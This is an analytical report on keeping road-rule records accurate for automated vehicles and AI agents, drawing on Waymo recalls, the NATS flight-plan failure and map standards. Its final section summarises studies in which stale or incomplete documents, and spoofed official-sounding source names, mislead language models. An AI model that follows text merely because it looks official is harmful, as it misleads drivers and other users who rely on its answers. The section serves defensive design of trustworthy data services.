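### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all its fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The company's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries.

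Waymo described the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned", so a record of the closures could have reached the cars before crews put out any signs. The cars missed the signs too, so neither their maps nor their sensors kept them out, and they entered the zones six times in nine days.

Waymo limited freeway driving after the April events until it had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures". An amended filing of 2 July lists new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one, as well as operational changes to "better identify" pre-planned zones. The operational changes also suggest that Waymo's records of planned closures were incomplete, late or wrong about location.

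But the filing doesn't establish where the failure lay. The field for the cause is blank in both the amended version and the NHTSA version of 17 June, and there is no mention of a closure feed in either. The road authority may have published the closures late or not at all. Waymo may have failed to load them, or put them on the wrong stretch of road. Or the cars may have had the right entry and their software overrode it, as Waymo partly blames the software's tendency to put avoiding other freeway hazards first. The custodian would need to act in the first case, and Waymo in the other two.

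Slow delivery to the cars is a less likely cause. Waymo changed the maps of all affected vehicles by 20 April that spring as an interim remedy in a separate recall over flooded roads, according to NHTSA (2026). The Bay Area events are weaker evidence about records, because Waymo did not describe those zones as pre-planned and attributes the error to how the cars weighed hazards.

The June remedy didn't last. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice, quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.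 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and on 19 November filed a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the remedy.

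Better closure data would probably have prevented some of these events, though no feed will fix a car that drives between cones. Regulators could find out how many it would have prevented with little effort. For every entry into a closed road, the operator should have to report whether the closure was in a public record, when it appeared there and when the car received it. Without those three facts, a state road department can't tell whether its feed failed.

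California already sends some closures to operators directly. Under its new rules, officials can respond to an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. An operator whose cars violate the zone risks permit restrictions or suspension (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The same channel could carry notices of planned roadworks.

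### Making users report errors in the Netherlands

However good the reporting, some entries will be wrong, and the people who use them are often the first to notice. In the Netherlands, a public body that has reasonable doubts about an entry in one of the country's ten key registers must by law report them to the organisation responsible for that entry. The registers cover people, companies, addresses and buildings, land, vehicles and other basic facts. Public bodies must use the data that the law designates as authentic, and may not keep rival versions for the same purpose.

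If a tax official finds that a house in the address register is now a car park, the official must notify the municipality, which keeps the entry and decides whether to correct it. The municipality can mark the entry as under investigation, and every other user sees the mark. The duty to use the entry lapses during the investigation, so the official doesn't have to tax the car park as a house. Members of the public can report mistakes in the maps through a website of the Kadaster, the national land registry and mapping agency.

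The duty to use the register and the duty to report its errors support each other. If officials could quietly correct their own copies, they would have no reason to report errors, and the register would slowly get worse. Requiring officials to use the register without giving them a way to report errors would be worse still, because everyone would repeat the same mistakes.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2014 that, in practice, citizens could have great trouble getting an error corrected once it had spread from one register to other agencies. In 2021 the government opened a central desk for such cases. The duty also depends on someone doubting an entry. A clerk who pastes an address into a form does not question it, and a program that reads only the register has nothing to check it against.

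Automated vehicles can check the record against what their sensors detect, so they are better suited than most clerks to a duty to report errors. The ISO standard for electronic traffic rules lets a vehicle report a discrepancy but leaves it to others to make reporting mandatory. A country could do so as a condition of authorising the vehicle, so that an operator whose cars detect a 30 sign where the record has 50 must report it within a day. Waymo, for example, could then no longer correct its private map without reporting the error in the public one.

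### Fleets that notice changes

Cars already send observations back to mapmakers. The Israeli company Mobileye, for example, builds maps from small packets of data that cameras in its customers' cars collect. On a busy road, such a fleet can detect a new sign within an hour.

One car's report isn't enough to change an entry, because cameras make mistakes. Suppose a camera misreads a sign on one pass in 50. If the errors were independent, three cars would all misread it about eight times in a million. But cars with the same camera software will often misread the same muddy sign in the same way, so three reports from one brand may be little better evidence than one. A custodian should look for agreement between different makes, or at least between passes on different days and in different light.

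Waiting for three reports to agree takes longer where traffic is thin. If one suitably equipped car a month uses a lane in Powys, three reports take about three months, which brings back the 90-day delay and the 5.5 per cent. Fleets therefore help least on quiet roads, where the council's own report matters most. They also can't help on streets without signs. They are useful for unplanned closures and as a check on authorities that forget to report, but they can't replace the authorities' reports.

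The public custodian may also have to pay private holders for their data. The EU's traffic data regulation doesn't oblige them to share it free of charge, and its preamble recommends fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms when authorities obtain vehicle data for tasks such as road maintenance. Swapping data is cheaper, as in Data for Road Safety, a European scheme in which car makers, map firms and governments exchange warnings of hazards such as slippery roads without charging one another. A custodian could offer a similar exchange for speed limits, giving companies early notice of new orders in return for reports of discrepancies.

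### Who looks after imported data

Sponsors of a new, empty record are tempted to fill it with any large dataset available. OpenStreetMap volunteers did this in the United States in 2007 and 2008, when they loaded the Census Bureau's road map. Nagaraj used the import as a natural experiment in *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* (2021), because some counties received a more complete version of the census map than others for reasons unrelated to the volunteers.

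The counties that started with better data attracted fewer contributors and fewer later edits, and their maps were worse in the long term. Nagaraj's explanation is that people look after what they have built themselves, and a ready-made map left them less to build. Because the difference in starting data was close to accidental, the study is good evidence that the import itself reduced the later work.

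This may apply less to a state record, since council officers update speed limits as part of their job. The risk seems greatest where a central government fills the record and expects councils to maintain it. Under England's digital traffic orders, a vendor could convert a council's old orders in one batch, and the council's staff might never look at the result. Leaving the record empty to motivate them would be wrong, because vehicles need the old orders as much as the new ones. The custodian could instead have each council check and sign a sample of its imported entries, and name the person who will answer discrepancy reports about them.

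### Checking, logging and announcing a correction

In the earlier invented example of the housing estate near Mill Lane, the speed limit fell from 50 mph to 30 mph on 1 March 2026. Somebody recorded the new limit against the wrong stretch of road, and on 20 March a delivery van reported a 30 sign where the record has 50. A sensible custodian would proceed as follows.

1. **Mark the entry as disputed at once**, before anyone knows who is right, and acknowledge the report. Vehicles that can read the mark then use the lower value.
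2. **Check the traffic order before the road.** Comparing the entry with the signed order takes minutes. A site visit or a recent photograph is necessary only if the order matches the entry, which would mean that the sign is wrong and that a crew has to remove it.
3. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** If the slip came from a supplier's conversion tool, every order in that batch may have it.
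4. **Add a new version without erasing the old one.**
5. **Send the correction out**, with the old value, the new value and the reason, and tell whoever reported the error what happened.

Maintainers should correct the most dangerous errors first, starting with missing closures, then limits recorded too high, then limits recorded too low. Because a limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, a second person should approve any correction that raises a limit.

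The log needs two dates for each version, one for the law and one for the record.

| Version | Limit | In force from | In the record from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 mph | 2 May 2011 | 6 October 2025 |
| 2 | 30 mph | 1 March 2026 | 21 March 2026 |

If a car hit a cyclist on 10 March, separate columns for the date the speed limit changed and the date the change was recorded would let an investigator see that the limit was 30 and that the record still gave 50. With a single "last updated" field, or with the old value overwritten, the investigator would have to guess. The two dates also give the custodian the reporting delay, 20 days in this case. The custodian should publish the average delay for each council, because a council that takes 90 days is unlikely to notice until somebody compares it with a neighbour that takes five.

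The custodian should send urgent corrections straight to every republisher, since some may not download a newly posted file. It should number them in sequence, as chart corrections are, so that the receiving software can detect a gap and request the missing ones. Republishers should confirm when they have loaded a correction and when it has reached their customers' vehicles, and the custodian should publish those times for each named republisher. Drivers in Wales and anyone buying a sat-nav could then have looked up which brands still had the old limits.

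## Measuring quality and telling vehicles how far to rely on the record

A custodian can correct the entry for Mill Lane once a delivery van reports an error in it. A developer must also decide how far its vehicles may rely on the thousands of entries with no reported errors, so it needs to know how good the record is and how the custodian measured its quality.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it tells the user | A failure on Mill Lane |
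|---|---|---|
| Positional accuracy | How far recorded positions are from the true ones | The 30 mph limit starts 60 metres too far north |
| Completeness | What is missing, and what is in the file but shouldn't be | The file has no weight limit for the bridge |
| Currency | How many entries still match the world | The limit changed on 1 March, and the file still has 50 |
| Logical consistency | Whether the entries fit together | Two roads share one identifier |
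| Integrity | Whether anything has altered an entry since the custodian vouched for it | A conversion program turns 30 into 80 |

ISO's standard on geographic data quality also includes thematic accuracy, which measures whether a value such as a speed limit was right in the first place. Integrity doesn't cover this, so a file in which a clerk typed 50 instead of 30 still has perfect integrity if it reaches the car unaltered.

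The accuracy a position needs depends on how close the nearest wrong answer is. Suppose a service road runs 12 metres from a motorway, and a car assumes it is on whichever road is nearer. It picks the wrong one when the map's error and its own positioning error add up to more than 6 metres towards the other road. If both errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, that happens about 8 per cent of the time. Cutting the map's error to 1 metre reduces this to about 3 per cent, but even a perfect map would leave it at about 2 per cent. Once the map's error is down to 1 metre, money is better spent on the car's positioning.

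A single percentage for a whole file can mislead. If 99 per cent of 10,000 speed limits are right, the 100 wrong ones may be scattered across the country or all in one town where a supplier converted the orders badly. A custodian should publish each measure by area and by type of entry.

### Zones of confidence and integrity classes

Some nautical charts are based on last year's sonar survey and others on depths that sailors took with a weighted line in the nineteenth century. Electronic charts therefore divide the sea into zones of confidence, which the International Hydrographic Organization defines. The table gives the margins of error, at roughly 95 per cent confidence, for a charted depth of 20 metres.

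| Zone | Position within | Depth within | Did the survey search the whole seabed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 m | 0.7 m | Yes |
| A2 | 20 m | 1.4 m | Yes |
| B | 50 m | 1.4 m | No |
| C | 500 m | 3 m | No |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | No |
| U | Nobody has assessed it | | |

A ship that needs 16 metres of water can cross a spot charted at 20 metres in zone A1 with over three metres to spare. In zone C the real depth there could be only 17 metres, and the survey may have missed a rock, so a careful captain would go round. A program can apply the same rule, because the zone is a field in the chart data.

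Aviation classifies data by the harm an error could do. ICAO defines critical data, such as the position of a runway's threshold, as data that would very probably put an aircraft at risk of catastrophe if corrupted. Data are essential if that probability is low and routine if it is very low. The traditional targets are no more than one corrupted value in 100 million for critical data, one in 100,000 for essential and one in 1,000 for routine. To detect corruption on the way to the cockpit, authorities attach a checksum, a short number computed from the data that no longer matches if the data change.

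A road record needs both a rating of how good each entry is, like a chart zone, and a standard for how good it has to be, like an aviation class. The custodian would set a required class for each type of entry and assess the confidence of each individual entry. A vehicle would rely on an entry alone only where its confidence met the requirement. A speed limit that a supplier converted from a 1998 order, and that no council officer has read since, would count as unassessed. A vehicle could use it only alongside the sign, and would follow the lower of the two limits.

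### Waymo's utility pole

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that such a collision could happen when four conditions coincided:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
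2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The sensors evidently detected the pole, since the software gave it a score. The map could still have kept the car away, but the edge was missing. Waymo's remedy included making the map meet its own specifications near poles, so the map had been incomplete by that standard. The filing doesn't give the number of poles without an edge.

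The map and the sensors may tend to fail together at a pole in an alley without a kerb, because such a pole is unusual both for the people who draw the map and for the software that assesses objects.

The filing lists two recalled components, the driving software from before the 29 May release and the map from before the 4 June update. Waymo produced map updates between 21 May and 4 June and installed the new software between 29 May and 3 June. All 672 vehicles had both by 6 June, 16 days after the collision. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 5 June that the problem warranted a report to the regulator, and the company filed it on 10 June, after the repair was complete.

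The map's role is harder to find in the regulator's own record. NHTSA (2024) files the recall under self-driving software, calls the map "map software" and mentions only a software update as the remedy. Waymo's 2026 filing on freeway construction zones, also published by NHTSA, lists the driving system as the only component, although the remedy included better identification of planned roadworks. A researcher who counted map defects by recall category would find none in either case. Regulators could easily fix this by adding a category for map data.

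### Two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control system stopped processing flight plans automatically. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. No waypoint, or named point on a route, was in the wrong place.

1. Eurocontrol added extra waypoints to the airline's plan, as it normally does, and sent it to NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control.
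2. NATS's software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and looked for the point where it would leave.
3. It rejected the first two candidates because they were among Eurocontrol's additions and not in the airline's own plan.
4. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The airline's plan contained a DVL, so the software accepted it.
5. The airline's DVL was Devils Lake in North Dakota. The flight now appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered.
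6. The software raised a critical error and disconnected itself. The backup took over, read the same plan and did the same.

All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, but a busy hour typically brings 800. The operator, NATS, found in its own investigation that automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and fully resumed at 14:32. Cancelled and delayed flights still left a backlog of passengers for the rest of the week. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million. Neither report found a safety incident.

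More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and the software had processed over 15 million plans in five years without causing a delay. The panel lists four conditions that had to coincide, and NATS counts six. NATS also found that the design included logic that would have handled the case, but that the manufacturer had left it out of the code. Testing didn't cover the combination. A permanent fix followed on the night of 18 September.

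The software would still have failed if all the positions had been accurate, complete and current, because a code that names two places is a fault of logical consistency. This fault can be avoided in rule records on land by giving each road a unique identifier and checking the position as well as the identifier.

NATS's software was right to refuse an impossible route, but it should not have stopped processing every other flight plan too. Its log didn't identify the plan responsible, so engineers couldn't simply remove it, and the backup failed too because it ran the same logic on the same data. A vehicle that finds an impossible entry in a map update should treat only that entry as unknown, record which one it was, and keep the rest.

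### How safety standards sort map errors

Carmakers divide the causes of failure among several standards. Kuhn (2023) shows how this division applies to maps in *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, a talk on a draft ISO specification for automated driving. ISO 26262 covers hardware or software that doesn't work as specified. ISO 21448 covers misuse, as well as sensors and algorithms that work as specified but aren't good enough. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

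The draft singles out "reliable map attributes", those whose errors would significantly affect safety or availability, and sorts their errors into five types. It also separates attributes whose errors a vehicle can detect from those whose errors it can't. The examples and the last column are illustrative and don't come from the draft.

| Type | Example | Could the vehicle notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world change | Wales lowers its default limit | Only where there is a sign |
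| Map inaccuracy | A lane line is half a metre off | Usually, by comparing it with the paint |
| Other map data error | Waymo's map lacks an edge by a pole | Perhaps, if the sensors judge the object correctly |
| Update interruption | A sat-nav still runs from an old SD card | Yes, if updates carry a number or date |
| Localisation error | The map is right but the car places itself on the service road | Sometimes, from signs or landmarks |

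The same error in a record can fall under different standards, depending on its cause. If the record gives a speed limit of 80 where the order sets 30, the error comes under ISO 26262 if a bug in a conversion program caused it, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an intruder did. An error that arises because the real world has changed is harder to place, since no component has broken and nobody has attacked anything. It fits best under ISO 21448, as a limit of the design that the developer has to plan for.

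### What approval rules ask of a map

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles. It mentions maps in three places. The manufacturer must describe "maps and positioning" in its application, include mapping in its system diagram, and document any change it makes to map data for a test, showing that the change didn't affect the result. The regulation doesn't specify how accurate maps must be or how often they must be updated.

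The regulation governs the vehicle's behaviour rather than its map. The system must obey traffic rules, recognise the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and cope with roadworks and changing speed limits. That is reasonable for a vehicle that may not use a detailed map at all. But a manufacturer can update its map the week before the test, much as it can before the test drive for speed assistance. The regulation also requires the vehicle to record which software version was running when something went wrong, but not which map version. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell whether a car had received a map correction.

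The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment that has applied since 24 March 2026, lets manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking. It requires the "availability, compatibility and security" of any outside information these cars rely on, but doesn't mention accuracy. It also extends the duty to arrange proper safety management to every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying a driving system, including service providers. That probably covers a map supplier under contract, but not a council whose speed limits the supplier has copied.

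The United Nations rules are newer. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They include common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The UN's legal office received draft Regulation 185 on 28 July, and governments have six months from the office's notice to block it (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

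According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service and its safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Any threshold for map errors is therefore likely to come from the manufacturer's safety case. A regulator should ask the manufacturer to state there which entries the vehicle relies on, how often they are wrong, and what the vehicle does when they are wrong.

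The third can be tested. The EU regulation already requires authorities to check how a system reacts to a fault in any single unit. An authority could apply this to the map by deleting an edge near a pole or raising a speed limit from 30 to 50, and observing how the car responds.

### Giving driving software a wrong map

Researchers have begun to run such tests on a smaller scale. Most of these tests score software that draws a lane-level map from a car's sensors as it drives, using an older map as a guide. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the drawn lines match the real ones.

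*D2HDMap* (2026) used a stored map of the paths that vehicles follow through lanes, and shifted or rotated the car's position by random amounts. Without errors the software scored 44.8. Position errors of 0.5 metres cut this to 38.8, 1 metre to 36.0 and 2 metres to 31.8, so the first half-metre caused nearly half the loss seen at 2 metres. Rotation errors of 2.5 degrees, with no shift, lowered the score by 7.5 points. Training with deliberate errors raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across the noisy conditions, but made no real difference at 0.5 metres.

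*NavMapFusion* (2025) tested software that combines sensor data with an ordinary navigation map, from which the researchers deleted lines at random. With more than 70 per cent of the lines missing, the software did worse than with no map. In some cases it also left out parts of the road that its sensors detected, because the map didn't have them. Deleting 10 per cent of the lines during training gave the best results overall. Supporters of maps value them as an independent check on the sensors, but software that blends the two can lose that independence.

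*Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) tries to keep software from copying a map's mistakes by training it in three ways: with no earlier information, with its own recent predictions, and with those predictions plus a map. Its tests use types of error that were absent from training, which is sensible because real errors seldom resemble the ones researchers create.

Driving without an HD map has its own drawbacks. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compared a textbook planner with a learned one in simulation, both using the same learned perception. The textbook planner scored higher with every kind of obstructing car, for example 45.4 against 26.6 when the car was standing still. But it left the route more often in turns, because the perception software often missed the branch that the route took. A simple map of the road network contains that branch.

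Apart from the planner study, these experiments measure how well a system draws a map rather than how well it drives, and a ten-point drop can't be converted into a number of crashes. Randomly deleting parts of the map is also a milder test than real change, which tends to make the map wrong and confuse the sensors at the same junction.

*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 junctions have changed, and a detector catches 90 per cent of changes but raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of unchanged junctions. It will report 9 real changes and about 100 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If it must flag a junction on two independent passes before raising an alarm, that figure rises to nearly 90 per cent, but it will catch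 only 8 of the 10 changes.

### Thirty thousand checks

A custodian may want to show that fewer than 1 entry in 10,000 is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To claim 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000, so:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 entry in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 checks if none finds an error, or about 47,400 if one does. If each check cost £10, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30,000 would cost £300,000, about eight times the £37,000 that each English highway authority is receiving for digital orders. The whole grant would pay for 3,700 checks, and if none found an error, they would show only that fewer than about 1 entry in 1,200 is wrong.

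| Error rate to rule out | Checks without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Nobody can verify by sampling that critical data meets aviation's target, so aviation relies on procedures such as checksums. Testing whole vehicles runs into the same problem. The European Commission's regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that takes about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 taxis, each running 20 hours a day, just over four years.

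The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the checkers miss nothing. If they overlook half the errors, they need to check twice as many entries. Checking 30,000 entries from Kent also doesn't show how accurate the record is in Cumbria, where a different supplier may have converted the orders.

A sample also measures the record's quality only on the day it is taken. If each speed limit changes once every five years on average, keeping outdated entries below 1 in 10,000 means correcting each one within about four and a half hours of the change. No council will manage that by updating the record afterwards, but it can by publishing the new limit before it takes effect. The custodian can then focus its checks on the start dates and on old orders that nobody has read for decades.

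## Giving AI agents access to public records

A car maker chooses its map before it sells the car, so a regulator can ask how good the map is. An AI agent usually chooses its source after it receives a task, and it may choose a different one the next day. The custodian of a record can't test every agent that might use it, but can decide how agents access the record and what information comes with each entry.

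### From a question to an answer

Agents get outside data by searching the web or calling an interface built for programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, has become the usual way to connect agents to such interfaces. An MCP server sits between the model and a data source and gives the model a list of tools, each with a description of what it fetches and which inputs it needs.

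*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, describes the steps in a pilot at the US General Services Administration. One example question is what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018.

1. The model checks whether any server it can reach has a suitable tool. Here it finds one that fetches local health estimates from PLACES, a dataset of the American public health agency CDC.
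2. It looks up the values the tool needs, which are the year, the measure and the type of area.
3. The server turns those values into a query to the dataset's ordinary interface.
4. The reply comes back through the server to the model.
5. The model interprets the reply and answers, or, if it is acting as an agent, takes the next action.

The third and fourth steps are conventional software, which a custodian can test. The model can go wrong in the others.

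In July 2025 the team asked two general chatbots, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for specific figures. They were right 2.1 per cent of the time on PLACES and never on USAspending, the federal spending database. When the researchers pasted the correct reply into the prompt, GPT-4.1 almost always read it correctly, so the difficulty was in finding the data. When the team used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, with MCP servers it had built, accuracy rose from 18 to 95 per cent. The agency's announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes this as an improvement "by 95%", but the gain was 77 percentage points. The measured accuracy probably overstates how well the servers work, because the panels were small and the team counted only the questions that its tools could answer.

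Some of the chatbots' errors on PLACES came from confusing the release year with the year the data describes. The 2024 release contains data from 2022, but chatbots asked for 2022 figures used the 2022 release. An agent could similarly confuse the date a road record was published with the date it takes effect.

Having a server also made the model less likely to decline questions it couldn't answer. The chatbots had refused 22 per cent (ChatGPT) and 80 per cent (Gemini) of the retrieval questions, while Claude with the servers refused in only 3.4 per cent of trials. Those are different models, so the comparison is rough. But the team also saw Claude use tools on questions they didn't fit, and give wrong answers where it had previously not answered. An agent guiding a lorry could make the same mistake if it had a tool for speed limits but none for bridge heights.

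### Official servers and other people's

The US Government Publishing Office now runs an official MCP server for GovInfo, its archive of federal publications, as a public preview. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the preview offers basic search and retrieval, uses the same data as the website, and returns the same response to any model that makes the same request. Every custodian's server should be this consistent so that an investigator can repeat a query, although two models may still interpret the same response differently.

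Britain's trade department has connected AI to live government data through MCP with single sign-on, according to a post by Mills and Chernbumroong (2026), *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI*. Single sign-on lets the data owner see which member of staff is behind a request, which matters for records that aren't public. For public records of road closures, a login would mostly keep out small users, but the custodian still needs to limit how many requests each agent can send.

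Companies also republish public records for agents. In September 2025 Google added an MCP server to Data Commons, which gathers statistics from many public bodies. Users first had to run the server in their own Python installation, but Google has hosted it since February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). In December 2025 Google announced an MCP server for Maps, which gives agents data on places, weather and travel times.

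Google's consumer terms for Maps bar people from using it with other companies' products for real-time navigation or to control autonomous vehicles, except through Google's own features. They also warn that real conditions may differ from the map and tell people to use their own judgement. A driver can check conditions by looking through the windscreen, but an agent that books a van passes on the route without the warning. The terms for agents should therefore require that warnings accompany the data.

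Outside developers also build servers for agencies' data. Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial servers for the US census and one for USAspending that its developer built without the agency. They propose a federal registry, perhaps on Data.gov, that would list only servers that agencies have tested. They leave open who must correct a faulty server and warn its users. The simplest answer is that the custodian of a record runs its official server and corrects errors in both the record and the server.

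The US Commerce Department's January 2025 guidelines ask agencies to structure open data so that AI systems can interpret it, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology suggests that agencies explore the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Mendoza and colleagues summarise this guidance as mainly about helping models find and understand data. Experiments suggest that knowing when an entry stops applying matters just as much.

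### Old documents that overturn right answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and gave it one genuine but outdated document. With a neutrally worded prompt, the document overturned 30 per cent of the correct medical answers from a small Llama model and 37 per cent from a small Qwen model. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 66 and 75 per cent. Developers who want an agent to respect official data will naturally write such an instruction.

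GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a separate stress test. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so they were using the documents but not checking whether the documents still applied.

The same study tested which kind of date helps. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers changed only the question's date, so that the old document was valid in one version and out of date in the other. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

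Sorting search results by date is a common way to keep agents from using outdated records, but it does not reliably improve their answers. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches over successive versions of facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the 468 questions, all of which asked for the current version. Re-sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5 per cent of the time. But the old version was still among the results, and one of the two models that read them answered worse than it had before the re-sorting.

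A custodian's server should therefore leave superseded versions out of its normal reply and send them only when somebody asks for them by date.

Murshed's other result supports giving every road a stable identifier. A method that matched facts by exact name ranked the current version first 97 per cent of the time when the texts used full names, but only 17 per cent of the time when later texts used short forms.

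### When an entry is missing

Out-of-date entries are at least visible. A gap, such as an old order missing from England's traffic order service, isn't.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested something close to this with the numbered documents that set internet standards. Four models had to check whether an answer cited a document that a newer one had replaced. They saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. When they also saw a line from a correct register of replacements, they each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the links from the register, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each model still caught.

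| Model | No register | Register: "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Headed as an unverified note | With a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with an incomplete register than with none, even though the models had both documents. The more careful wording "no replacement recorded", though accurate, hardly helped. The warning restored most of the catches for every model except Gemma, the smallest.

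The test also included 48 older documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of them when it had the register without a warning, but eight with the warning, the same number as with no register. The models seem to have ignored the register instead of weighing it against the texts. These are small samples from one subject, but they suggest that a general warning on a road record would lead agents to distrust its good entries too. It would be better to state street by street where the record is complete, for example that a council has entered every order for Bridgend but none made before 2026 for the surrounding villages.

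### When sources disagree

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, buildings and events, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models' answers favored government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals or social media users, which is a sensible order.

Relying on models to prefer government sources has two problems. The government agencies in the test were fictional, and their names alone were enough for models to favor them. Anyone can type "Civil Registry" above a table, so software has to check where an entry came from before the model reads it. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse the preference. If a council reopens a road and five websites still have the old closure notice, the model may report the road as closed. The experiments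 covered older open models, and newer ones may be less affected, but a developer can avoid the problem by having the agent query the custodian first and use the web only if the custodian has no answer.

Most of the models chose one of the two tables more often than not, even when they were allowed to answer that the question couldn't be settled. Developers therefore can't count on an agent to stop and ask a person, and have to write ordinary code that specifies when it should.

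### What each answer should carry

The table shows a reply to an invented query about a closed road. It includes the fields that such a reply needs, based on these experiments and the earlier cases.

| Field | In this reply | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | County council, highways team | Models give weight to official names |
| Identifier and version | Closure 1147, version 2, road ID for Mill Lane | The agent can ask for a newer version of the same entry |
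| In force from and until | 2 November 2026, 07:00, to 6 November, 18:00 | Explicit end dates worked far better than publication dates |
| Last check and next update | Checked 5 November, 16:10; next due 6 November, 18:00 | A missed update shows that nobody is watching the entry |
| Confidence | Closure confirmed by the crew | A permit alone doesn't prove that work has begun |
| Coverage | All planned closures on this road; emergencies may be missing | Agents otherwise read a gap as an open road |
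| Signature | The council's digital signature | Software can check the issuer and detect changes |
| Contact for errors | Address for discrepancy reports | A driver or agent can report that the entry is wrong |

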